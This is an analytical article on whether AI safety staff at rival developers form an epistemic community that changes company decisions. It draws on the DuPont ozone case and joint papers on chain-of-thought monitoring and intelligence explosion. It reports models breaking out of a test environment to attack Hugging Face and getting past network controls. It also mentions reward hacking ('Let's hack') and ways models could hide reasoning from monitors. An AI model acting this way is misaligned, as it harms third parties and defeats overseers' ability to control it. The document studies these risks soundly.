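# Coordination among AI safety teams at rival developers and its effect on company decisions

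## Safety teams, line managers and the decisions at stake

AI safety teams work inside the companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) to find, measure and reduce the risks of their own company's models. Most advise the managers and executives who decide what the company trains and sells, and who weigh that advice against deadlines, budgets and competitors' progress. The leading companies build similar models by similar methods, so their safety teams face much the same problems. Coordination among these teams ranges from reading one another's papers to agreeing on a common test for a dangerous ability. It may not change what any company does, because the people who would have to act on it are mostly outside the safety teams.

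A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. By the time METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a safety framework, a policy stating which capabilities call for which safeguards. They were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six more had promised a framework under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, first signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but had not published one. Several of the twelve do not compete to build the most capable model, and much of what outsiders know about safety staff concerns only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

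*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers that three AI companies published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest share, 39 per cent, dealt with training models on human feedback in cases where people struggle to judge the output. Another 24 per cent tried to translate a model's internal numbers into concepts people can understand, 13 per cent dealt with behaviour on unusual inputs, and 11 per cent with tests for dangerous capabilities. The count excludes unpublished research and predates the models of the past two years. Safety staff also do work that rarely becomes a paper, such as testing a model before its release or monitoring it for misbehaviour in use.

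### Line authority and advice

Students of organisations distinguish line from staff. Line managers, such as the head of a product, the director of a training run or the chief executive, have authority over a part of the business and answer for its results. Staff, in this sense, are specialists who inform or check the line, as lawyers and auditors do. "Safety staff" ordinarily means the employees who work on safety, so "line manager" and "adviser" are clearer terms. Only the line manager has a decision right, the recognised authority to approve, delay or stop something. An adviser lacks that right even if they know more than anyone else in the company and the chief executive listens to them.

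OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates advice from decisions. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership may approve or reject the recommendation. But the group's members are themselves company leaders, so the same person can advise on one matter and decide another. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, spoke as a line manager in August 2026 when she told reporters that teams could not continue their work until training runs met new security requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

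Advisers can also make some small decisions themselves. When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Safety staff can therefore pause a running job, but leadership still decides the launch date.

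### What managers decide

The first decision is whether to start a training run, and a later one is whether to continue it. A training run is the long computation in which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well. It usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns patterns from a large body of text, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards success. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security. Of the twelve company frameworks that METR compared, eight contained conditions for halting development and nine contained conditions for halting release. These counts cover only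 written policies, which are weaker evidence than the companies' actions.

Between training and release, employees use a new model for code and research, often with access to the company's own systems, before the public has heard of it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company paused access to a model built for long tasks, after limited internal use exposed kinds of failure that its tests had missed. Outsiders see little of this stage unless the developer chooses to describe it.

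Release means making a model available to people outside the company. A manager can limit release to selected customers or switch off some of the model's abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This put Astra at the highest risk level in the company's framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* paired the finding with stronger safeguards for release rather than a refusal to release the model.

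Managers also choose a model's architecture, or internal design, which affects monitorability, the extent to which an overseer can tell from the model's written reasoning what it is about to do. Since late 2024 many models have worked through problems in a written chain of thought that people and other software can read. A different design might be more capable but leave less to read. Three former OpenAI safety researchers said they had raised concerns of this kind inside the company, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. Developers choose the architecture early, so by the time of a safety review just before release, the choice is hard to reverse.

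Finally, managers decide how to divide computing power and people. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity being monitored, and that power has to be taken from other uses. Managers also decide where safety staff sit, which can be hard to establish from outside. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites both a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July and the company's reply that the team remains.

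### An imagined release

Suppose a developer plans to release a programming model in three weeks. A safety researcher runs an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. She gives the model 200 tasks in a sealed environment, tells it not to contact the internet, and counts three attempts to do so.

The concern could already have been lost in testing. If the true rate is 1.5 per cent, a test of 50 tasks would show no attempts almost half the time (0.985^50 ≈ 0.47). The tasks might also have been too short to bring out the behaviour, which is roughly what happened with OpenAI's long-running model in July.

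Staff may disagree about what a test result means. A product engineer may suspect a fault in the test environment when the researcher does not. Much then depends on who has the burden of proof, because a company that waits for proof of danger will carry on with the work in the meantime. In August 2026, early tests of Astra left OpenAI unable to rule out the highest risk level for cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI treated this doubt as reason enough to pause work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

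Suppose the researcher wins the argument. Her eight pages become one line in the release papers: "unauthorised network attempts, 1.5 per cent." That rate looks small, but if customers give the model a million such tasks a day, it amounts to 15,000 attempts daily. The line does not include that figure, and nobody in the meeting works it out. The head of the safety team may also decide not to raise the point, having two other objections to the same release and limited goodwill.

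If the line is not cut, it reaches an executive who knows that a competitor launched last week. She can release the model as it is or with network access switched off, wait for a test of 2,000 tasks, or cancel. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report carried by DT Next, describes a real exchange of this sort. Two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives answered that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The newspaper saw the messages, but the claim that no new protections followed comes from the two employees, who are unnamed. OpenAI's spokesman said the company takes such concerns seriously.

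Even a favourable decision can be reversed. For example, an executive might order network access turned off, only for customers to complain and the product team to turn it back on two months later without asking anyone.

Colleagues at a rival developer could have helped at several of these points. If they had seen the same behaviour in their own model, the theory that the test environment was faulty would have looked much weaker. An agreed pass mark used at both companies would have spared the researcher the argument over whether three in 200 is a lot.

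### From shared belief to changed decision

For safety staff at rival firms to change a decision by working together, five things have to happen.

1. Shared beliefs: staff at different developers agree on what produces a harm and what would prevent it. Political scientists have a name for a network of experts united in this way, an epistemic community.
2. Accepted tests: they agree on what evidence would settle whether a particular model poses that harm.
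3. Passage between firms: a finding made at one developer reaches people at another, in spite of trade secrets and the law on dealings between competitors.
4. Access to the decider: the finding gets to the person who holds the decision right, early enough and in a form that person can use.
5. Changed decision: that person does something different as a result.

A concern is less likely to get through the whole chain than through any single link. If each of the five links held 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of concerns would get through (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). Real links are not independent, since a test that several firms accept probably makes it easier to get an executive's attention. A respected safety team can also persuade its own chief executive without outside help, and an accident can change the executive's mind without any safety team, so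 a changed decision is poor evidence that staff at rival firms coordinated.

### What counts as a shift

The weakest way safety staff can influence a decision is to put it on the agenda, so that managers must consider an option they would otherwise have ignored. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described alarm inside both companies, drawing on more than two dozen sources. Business Today adds that some employees wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Two days before Mills's story appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly argued for a limit on the most powerful systems until reliable means of controlling them exist. The subject was plainly on the agenda by then, but neither company had announced a general halt, as Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*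 (2026) points out, and OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the week before.

A larger shift adds a condition, like the safeguards attached to Astra. A delay is larger still, and a stop is the largest. Some cases fit more than one category. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra to gain time to meet its safety criteria, and then released 6.2. This could count as stopping a version or as delaying the product line by some weeks.

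A decision can match the safety team's advice without having been influenced by it. The proper test is whether the manager would have decided otherwise if the safety staff had been absent and everything else had stayed the same. To test the effect of coordination across firms, a further comparison is needed, in which the team is present but has no contact with peers elsewhere. If the executive in the imagined release would have switched off network access on her own team's advice alone, the team influenced her decision but the rival's corroboration did not.

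Nobody can run that experiment on a real company, so the evidence has to come from dates, documents and comparisons between firms. The test also fails when two causes would each have been enough. If a regulator and a safety team both demand a delay, removing either one alone leaves the delay in place, so by this test neither caused it. Asking about details of the decision, such as the length of the delay or the safeguard the company picked, helps because outside pressure often doesn't determine them.

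The first alternative explanation to rule out is that the law required the decision. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* restates parts of the company's approach to meet specific legal duties there and in the European Union. A manager who follows such a document may just be obeying the law. However, METR had proposed such frameworks in 2023, before any statute required them, so some of what now looks like legal pressure may be the result of earlier expert influence.

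The influence of advice on company decisions is harder to separate from that of publicity and politics. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations deep access to its models and records, which safety researchers had long wanted. California was suing the company at the time over incidents in which it had allegedly lost control of its models, and OpenAI linked the agreement to its commitments under a White House accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

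Accidents may also influence company decisions. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The emails that DT Next describes had gone to executives months earlier and, according to the employees, changed nothing, whereas the training pause came within weeks of the attack. This rough comparison suggests that the accident had more effect than the advice. However, OpenAI gave the test results on Astra as a separate reason for slowing down, so the people who designed and ran those evaluations may also have contributed to the decision. A second pause, in September, came directly after a model in training got past network controls. It lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

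Customers can want the same things as safety staff. Delaney and colleagues note that a reputation for safety helps a developer win customers and recruits, and that training on human feedback, first developed as a safety technique, also made models more helpful. A manager may therefore fund such work without thinking about catastrophe. A delay can also look like caution when the run was over budget or short of processors and would have slipped anyway. That does not look like a good explanation of the August pause, since by OpenAI's own account the stricter security itself caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

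## How experts change decisions they do not control

Governments often decide matters that few ministers understand, on the advice of experts who have no power to decide. The main theory of how such experts can still affect the outcome comes from international relations. In *Introduction*, the American political scientist Peter Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. The essay opened a journal issue of case studies on subjects from whaling to nuclear weapons. Most later work on epistemic communities starts from his definition.

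### Haas's four criteria

Members of an epistemic community share four things. A group of scientists worried about a polluted bay can serve as an example.

1. Principled beliefs, the values that give members a reason to act. The scientists think the bay ought to be fit for fish and swimmers.
2. Causal beliefs about what produces the problem and which actions would lead to which results. They think that sewage is killing the fish and that a treatment plant would stop it.
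3. Notions of validity, the group's own criteria for weighing and accepting knowledge. They accept water samples taken by an agreed method and give little weight to fishermen's memories.
4. A common policy enterprise, meaning practices that members direct at a set of problems in the belief that human welfare will gain. They spend their working lives on cleaning up coastal water.

This combination distinguishes an epistemic community from a profession or an interest group. Economists share methods and knowledge but want different things from policy, while members of an interest group want the same thing but may not agree on causes. Under Haas's test, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. In the whaling study, this distinguished the whale biologists from both the industry's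 managers and the environmentalists. Any group, including AI safety staff, would find the test hard to meet.

Haas is interested in how agreement among experts comes to affect policy. The experts supply knowledge they agree on, and his account allows for that agreement to be mistaken.

### From uncertainty to a post in the ministry

The process begins with uncertainty. Leaders mostly rely on habit and established procedure, and Haas thinks it often takes a crisis to make them look for help. For example, they may not know how a physical process works, or their success may depend on what other governments choose. In calmer times a leader might consult only experts who support what she already wants. But under enough uncertainty she no longer knows which policy would serve her interests or who her allies will be, so it is harder for her to choose an adviser who suits them.

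Next, the experts interpret the problem for leaders, explaining how the process works and what is likely to follow from each course of action. This can change what a government thinks its interests are. For example, a ministry that regarded sewage as a problem for seaside towns may come to see it as a threat to the national fishing industry. The minister still makes the choice, but experts narrow the options by explaining which ones would fail.

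Haas calls the last step institutionalisation. Members of the community take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, where their view becomes part of routine procedure and can outlast the crisis. A government that has adopted the view may then persuade other governments. In the terms used for companies, some advisers gain decision rights, and the rest have colleagues who hold them.

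### Two cases between states

Haas had already applied the idea to the Mediterranean, whose coastal states agreed a joint plan against marine pollution in 1975. In a 1989 article he argued that the plan gave ecologists a way into their governments, where they turned national policy towards stricter controls and then pressed for broader rules. Other natural scientists allied themselves with the ecologists without sharing all of their values or causal beliefs. The influence may also have run the other way, because a government that already wanted cleaner water had more reason to appoint ecologists.

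In the arms control case, a group of American experts came to believe that systems for shooting down nuclear missiles would make both sides less safe, since each would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. The United States and the Soviet Union limited these systems in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Adler (1992) traces the treaty to these experts' ideas, which the American government used as the basis for its negotiations. He describes the group as several factions that found common ground against shared rivals, so a community may be able to influence policy without agreeing on everything. The group was at first only American, and its idea reached the Soviet Union largely because the American government adopted it and then negotiated, rather than because experts on both sides persuaded their own leaders.

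### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Each chlorine atom could destroy many molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation.

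In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas argued that atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers formed a community that gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them form their policies. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists members based on his account, including Molina and Rowland but also two senior US State Department officials, so some of the experts were already close to the decision. The chemical company DuPont is a harder test of expert influence, because its managers stood to lose a product. In 1985 it held half of the American market for CFCs and 27 per cent of the world market, according to Smith's (1998) study of the ethics of its strategy.

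DuPont's managers knew of the theory from the start. In the mid-1970s they promised publicly to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, but they did not settle who would judge the evidence. The company also spent about $1 million a year on atmospheric research. Consumers turned against aerosol cans, and in 1978 the American government banned CFCs in most of them. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because European governments rejected a ban and European companies went on selling.

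For some years the evidence seemed to support waiting. Reports by the US National Academy of Sciences in 1982 and 1983 put the likely loss of ozone at 2 to 4 per cent, down from earlier estimates of 10 to 15 per cent. DuPont's chemists had identified several replacements for CFCs by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete, and the company stopped funding the work.

In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence as CFC production was rising. They used models like those in a recent World Meteorological Organization report, and almost every scenario showed a significant loss of ozone. They concluded that production should not increase further. Senior managers agreed, and in September 1986 DuPont publicly supported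 an international limit. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 per cent cut in production by 2000.

DuPont still saw no case for stopping. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to American senators that the company stood by its old promise. *Du Pont*, a critical case study, describes the letter as part of a campaign against effective controls. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a scientific review of the measurements, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed advised the director of DuPont's CFC division to cut back production. Senior managers accepted the advice within days, and a policy statement of 24 March committed the company to a complete phase-out.

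The phase-out was slow. Smith notes that DuPont was still making CFCs in 1995, although by its own figures it had cut production for sale by 75 per cent since 1986. The company said that customers still needed the chemicals and that the American government had asked it to continue.

The dates suggest that science at least triggered DuPont's decision. The price of substitutes and the profits of the CFC division can hardly have changed between 4 and 24 March, whereas the panel's report gave DuPont's scientists something new to tell their managers. The company claimed that science played a larger part. One DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week, and *Du Pont's position on CFCs* presents the company's changes of position over the years as a response to the best available science.

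Maxwell and Briscoe explain the silence about money differently. They think DuPont's management had settled the commercial question in 1986. Ordinary CFCs made up only about 2 per cent of the company's sales and earned little, because the industry had too many factories. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. No customer would pay that price while the old chemicals were on sale, so the new market depended on governments restricting CFCs. DuPont expected strict American regulation with or without a treaty, and it preferred a treaty that bound its European rivals too.

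The scientific findings probably determined when DuPont acted, while expected regulation made the decision affordable by creating buyers for the substitutes. The availability of substitutes doesn't explain the decision by itself, because DuPont had candidates in the late 1970s and dropped them. The 1987 position of European producers suggests that the science wasn't enough either. They could read the same published research, but they had not been through an aerosol ban, and they accepted limits only at levels that left room for growth. DuPont would probably have kept to the 50 per cent cut for some years without the panel's findings, but if it had lacked a profitable alternative, the same advice might have led it to ask for more research, as it did in the 1970s. The two influences can't be separated further, because the panel's report also showed managers that regulation was about to tighten.

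The companies also influenced governments. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes how DuPont and its British rival ICI shaped governments' negotiating positions, first against a binding treaty and later in favour of one. An account in which scientists persuade governments, which then constrain companies, is therefore incomplete.

In this case, McFarland's position is the closest to an AI safety researcher's. He had no authority to close a factory, but he worked for the company and also sat on the outside panel, so a manager who dismissed his advice would have had to dismiss the panel's findings too.

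### When experts succeed

*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) lists the conditions under which earlier studies had found experts to be persuasive. Experts are more persuasive under uncertainty, particularly after a crisis or when leaders are unhappy with existing policy. They also have more influence when they can reach all the top decision-makers, and when they join the debate early enough to set its terms instead of trying to change the final decision. It helps if the problem concerns nature rather than society, if there is respected quantitative data, if the experts' goals fit the institution's existing norms, and if their opponents are divided.

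DuPont met most of these conditions in March 1988. Its scientists had data on a natural system, a route to senior managers and a company policy that already pointed towards substitutes. In 1975 they would have had a theory but no measurements, and a company set on defending its product. But the list combines findings from separate studies, mostly of single cases, and doesn't weight the conditions, so it doesn't show whether excellent access would make up for poor data.

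Cross's own hypothesis is that experts have more influence when they are cohesive. She proposes to judge cohesion by their selection and training, how often and how well they meet, their professional norms, and their common culture. One of her examples is senior military officials in the European Union. When their governments give them firm instructions that would break an existing consensus, they often stay away from the meeting and send a deputy to read the instructions out. Loyalty to colleagues from other countries has changed at least how they obey their own governments. Cohesion among safety staff at rival companies would have to achieve something similar, though the example doesn't establish that the governments changed their positions.

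She also disputes the weight Haas gives to crises. She argues that most international problems are uncertain most of the time, and that leaders may consult experts after a crisis without following their advice. A group that wants to be heard in a crisis may need to establish itself beforehand. Both points fit DuPont, which had hired McFarland several years before the ozone hole made his subject urgent.

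### Objections to the theory

Scholars who start from a successful agreement and look for experts behind it will usually find some, because almost any policy a government might adopt has a few experts in its favour, and they will look influential afterwards. Haas knew of this problem and recommended comparing countries where a community was active with countries where it was not, and comparing the periods before and after its activity. Cross complains that most later research consists of single cases. One of the better-known studies covers acid rain policy in the European Union, a setting that its author expected to favour experts.

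The 1992 collection does include evidence that experts' influence is limited. John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement after the Second World War found that expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from the political struggle. Haas also cites work on international commodity agreements, where experts came to agree that cooperation would bring no joint gain, and the attempt at coordination collapsed. Earlier research on science advice in the United States had found that scientists' influence was slight and short-lived. All this makes it believable that experts can sometimes influence decisions in the way the theory describes, but the theory is a poor guide to how often they do.

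One objection is that leaders pick the experts who suit them. Haas largely concedes this. He says some leaders want advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, and to have someone to blame if it fails. The American government had selected the original members of Adler's arms control group. Ronald Krebs, one of the critics Cross discusses, thinks leaders consult experts on technical detail and decide the basic questions without them. Haas replies that experts appointed for political reasons may still push policy in a direction the leaders did not intend.

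One can test this reply by looking for advice that went against what the employer wanted when it appointed the adviser. McFarland gave such advice. DuPont was opposing further controls when it hired him, and he later recommended curtailing the product. But this is only one case, and he made the recommendation when the company could afford to accept it.

Other critics say that experts win by bargaining and joining coalitions, like everyone else in politics, and that their knowledge contributes little. The ozone case partly supports them. Environmental groups and DuPont wanted restrictions on CFCs for different reasons, a type of alliance that Maxwell and Briscoe call "the green and the greedy". But the coalition also needed the experts' knowledge, because much of its influence in 1988 came from the panel's measurements.

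A deeper objection is that expert knowledge can't be separated from interest. Funding, career prospects and social assumptions affect which questions experts study. Haas accepts this but denies that every expert has the same bias or that the bias is permanent. He points to atmospheric scientists in the ozone case who worked for a company and stood by their findings even though these conflicted with their employer's immediate economic needs.

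DuPont's public statements are better evidence for the critics. The company stressed scientific uncertainty while it defended CFCs. Once it had committed to substitutes, it stressed the danger of delay, and in 1991 its executives encouraged the American regulator to speed up the timetable. The evidence had grown stronger by then, but the new emphasis also fit what DuPont now had to sell. It therefore helps to ask who has checked a finding. If people who stand to lose from it accept it under agreed rules of evidence, self-interest is a weaker explanation for their agreement.

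### When the decider is an employer

Influencing decisions can be easier from inside a company. Cross points out that experts within an institution often have direct access to its decisions, and a company's leaders can act without a treaty conference. DuPont's managers accepted the advice of March 1988 within days, while governments took about two years after the discovery of the ozone hole to agree on a 50 per cent cut.

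Advisers also differ in how independent they are. Molina and Rowland held university posts, so DuPont could dispute their theory in newspaper advertisements but could not remove them. Steed and McFarland were DuPont employees. A manager who dislikes an employee's finding can dismiss her, reassign her or ask someone else next time, and she knows this when she decides how firmly to write. A government can also drop a scientist from an advisory committee, but she usually keeps her salary and laboratory.

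A company normally also owns what its staff discover. This affects the validity criterion, because a community can't check a finding that its members aren't allowed to see. Scientists at many institutions could measure ozone, which is why the Trends Panel carried such authority. But the chemical companies held most of the knowledge about CFC substitutes, and Smith argues that DuPont's account of the substitutes changed with its strategy. The company first said that no effective substitutes existed, then that it could develop them, and later that they were not yet ready for every use. An unreleased AI model is more like the substitutes than the atmosphere, because outsiders can examine it only if the developer lets them.

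A company that delays may lose customers to a rival that does not. American CFC producers had learned this from the aerosol ban, and DuPont's support for the Montreal Protocol depended on assurances that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage. Fear of rivals also damages trust between experts. When DuPont's Steed tried through a trade association to persuade other producers to follow his company's lead, his scientific argument may have been sound, but the Europeans had reason to question a competitor's motives. They suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough in substitutes and wanted to profit from it.

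DuPont could also give up CFCs at little cost, because they were a small part of its sales and it hoped to sell the same customers something more profitable. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on their AI models for most of their income, so their managers have much more to lose by accepting similar advice.

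## What safety staff at rival firms believe in common

Safety staff at rival developers can't act as an epistemic community unless they agree on what makes AI dangerous and what would make it safer. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) that AI researchers in general already formed such a community. He cited a series of campaigns between 2013 and 2019 as evidence. In one, some 4,500 researchers in AI and robotics signed a letter of concern about weapons that select and kill targets by themselves. In another, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter in April 2018 against Project Maven, the company's work for the US Department of Defense. Google announced that June that it would not renew the contract.

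Belfield found that most of Cross's conditions for persuasive experts held. AI researchers could reach top decision-makers, for example, and had respected data on matters such as biased software. But he asserted without demonstrating that they shared causal beliefs and standards of proof, and the campaigns don't establish that they did. Two engineers may sign the same pledge not to work on weapons, one because she is a pacifist and the other because she thinks the software will fail. Belfield's community also included students, academics and campaigners, so it was much wider than the safety teams at a few companies. He left open whether it would stay cohesive as it grew, since newcomers would not have spent years at the same small conferences.

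Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied a narrower group, the people who work on AI safety. They analysed web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into one epistemic community. Its members shared an interest in existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good). They had since spread into technology companies, universities and policy organisations. Recruitment and research reinforced each other. A student might join a reading group, choose a career in safety on the community's advice, and keep reading papers from the same forums after joining a company.

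Agreement between safety researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI gives an outsider more reason to believe a view if they reached it separately, but adds little if both absorbed it from the same forum as students. People in an insular field can mistake their shared views for independent confirmation. Ahmed and colleagues stress that moral convictions and claims to knowledge are fused in the field's culture, so anyone who wants to judge the claims has to understand the culture first.

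### Written reasoning as a safeguard

Papers that employees of rival firms sign together are better evidence, because they commit the signers to particular claims. In July 2025, 41 people signed *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper about monitoring a model's written chain of thought. Eleven listed their affiliation as Google DeepMind, six as OpenAI and five as Anthropic, and one of the three senior authors came from each of these companies. Others worked at Meta, Amazon, the British government's AI Security Institute and independent research groups. The signers included both safety researchers and research leaders such as OpenAI's Pachocki. All signed as individuals, with a note distinguishing their views from their employers'.

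Their main causal claim is that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all leading models, have to put any long enough chain of reasoning into text. A transformer produces text one fragment at a time, and for each fragment, information passes through a fixed stack of layers in one direction. An intermediate result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it again when producing the next fragment. Because models first learn from human writing, they tend to use the text much as people would, so an overseer can usually follow it.

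Korbak and his co-authors are firm about the first half of this argument but more careful about the second. They write that people can read the reasoning "by default", but that a model could give words private meanings, or write down harmless reasoning while doing the harmful part internally. They also leave open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning, though they think many that involve planning and avoiding detection probably do. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, even though they don't need to, and some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in how a task was scored. Training could remove this habit of writing out reasoning when it isn't needed.

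Much of the paper is about how developers might lose this safeguard. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep a model's reasoning readable. If a developer instead rewards the reasoning for looking good, the model may learn to write reasoning that no longer reflects how it reached its answer. Even training on final answers could have this effect, since the same weights help produce both the answer and the reasoning. Some newer architectures reason in numbers rather than words, and may not need to write anything down.

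The recommendations are mild. The signers ask developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results in the system card (the document that describes a model and its risks), and consider them in decisions about training and release. They don't set a minimum score or call for a halt, and they accept that a developer might be right to give up a little monitorability for a much better-behaved model. They would also drop the request to publish results if the tests turned out to have no safety value. Haas expects an epistemic community to be willing to revise its position in this way.

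Twenty-two employees of three rival developers agreed on a mechanism and several ways it could fail, and they agreed that managers should consider it. A stronger demand would probably have attracted fewer signatures. The paper can't show how many of their colleagues disagreed, since there is no record of who declined to sign.

The agreement formed quickly. None of the 80 safety papers that Delaney and colleagues counted up to July 2024 was mainly about controlling a model that might not share its developer's aims. A year later, staff at all three companies were recommending a method for controlling such models. Models that reason at length in writing only became common in between, so the lack of earlier papers doesn't mean that staff had considered the idea and rejected it. These models gave every firm the same thing to study at the same time, and shared causal beliefs may form most easily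 under those conditions.

### The case for an intelligence explosion

A second joint paper, from September 2026, makes a larger and less certain claim. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, as well as Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. The last three signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

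The second paper's author list is weaker evidence about safety teams than the monitorability paper's. Only four authors list an AI company as an affiliation, and one of them, the economist Anton Korinek, also lists a university. None lists Google DeepMind. The computer scientist Dawn Song is listed under the University of California, Berkeley, but 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, describes her as a vice-president at Meta. Pachocki is the only company employee who signed both papers. The second paper therefore shows that a few senior people at rival firms share a worry with outside scientists, but it does not show what those firms' safety staff think.

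The proposed mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do research help build better systems, which then add more research capacity. Once such systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single developer's computers could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. But easy discoveries run out, so each advance takes more work than the last.

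Economists express the balance between these forces as a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is below 1 after AI has taken over all the research, progress slows as research gets harder. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and above 1 it accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months, so a year's progress at the present rate would take about five weeks.

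But the paper acknowledges that there may well be other obstacles. New ideas need testing, and tests need computing power. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models, but if they do, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. The paper also lacks data on which research tasks will resist automation, and direct evidence on how much slow steps, such as training runs that can take three months or more, would delay progress. It concludes only that there is a "coherent pathway" to an explosion that fits the existing evidence.

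Safety staff are more confident that AI will do most AI research within a few years. Some of their evidence comes from the companies. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Insiders are best placed to know such figures, but outsiders can't easily check them.

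This paper is addressed to governments, unlike the monitorability paper, which was for developers. Chan and his co-authors want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report how much research AI does, and having auditors based inside the companies. They also suggest conditions for continuing development, possibly including limits on how much a model's abilities may increase in a given period. They warn that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing down every company except a favoured one.

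### How large a risk, and from what

People can agree that a risk exists and still disagree about how large it is. In a survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that 77 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent thought people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth held both views if the same people answered both questions. The two views are consistent, but holding both would not lead a manager to delay a profitable model for long.

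Field also compared how strongly people in different occupations agreed with statements about AI, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Safety researchers agreed far less than others that the risks are overstated or that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
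| We can always turn off a badly behaved AI | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

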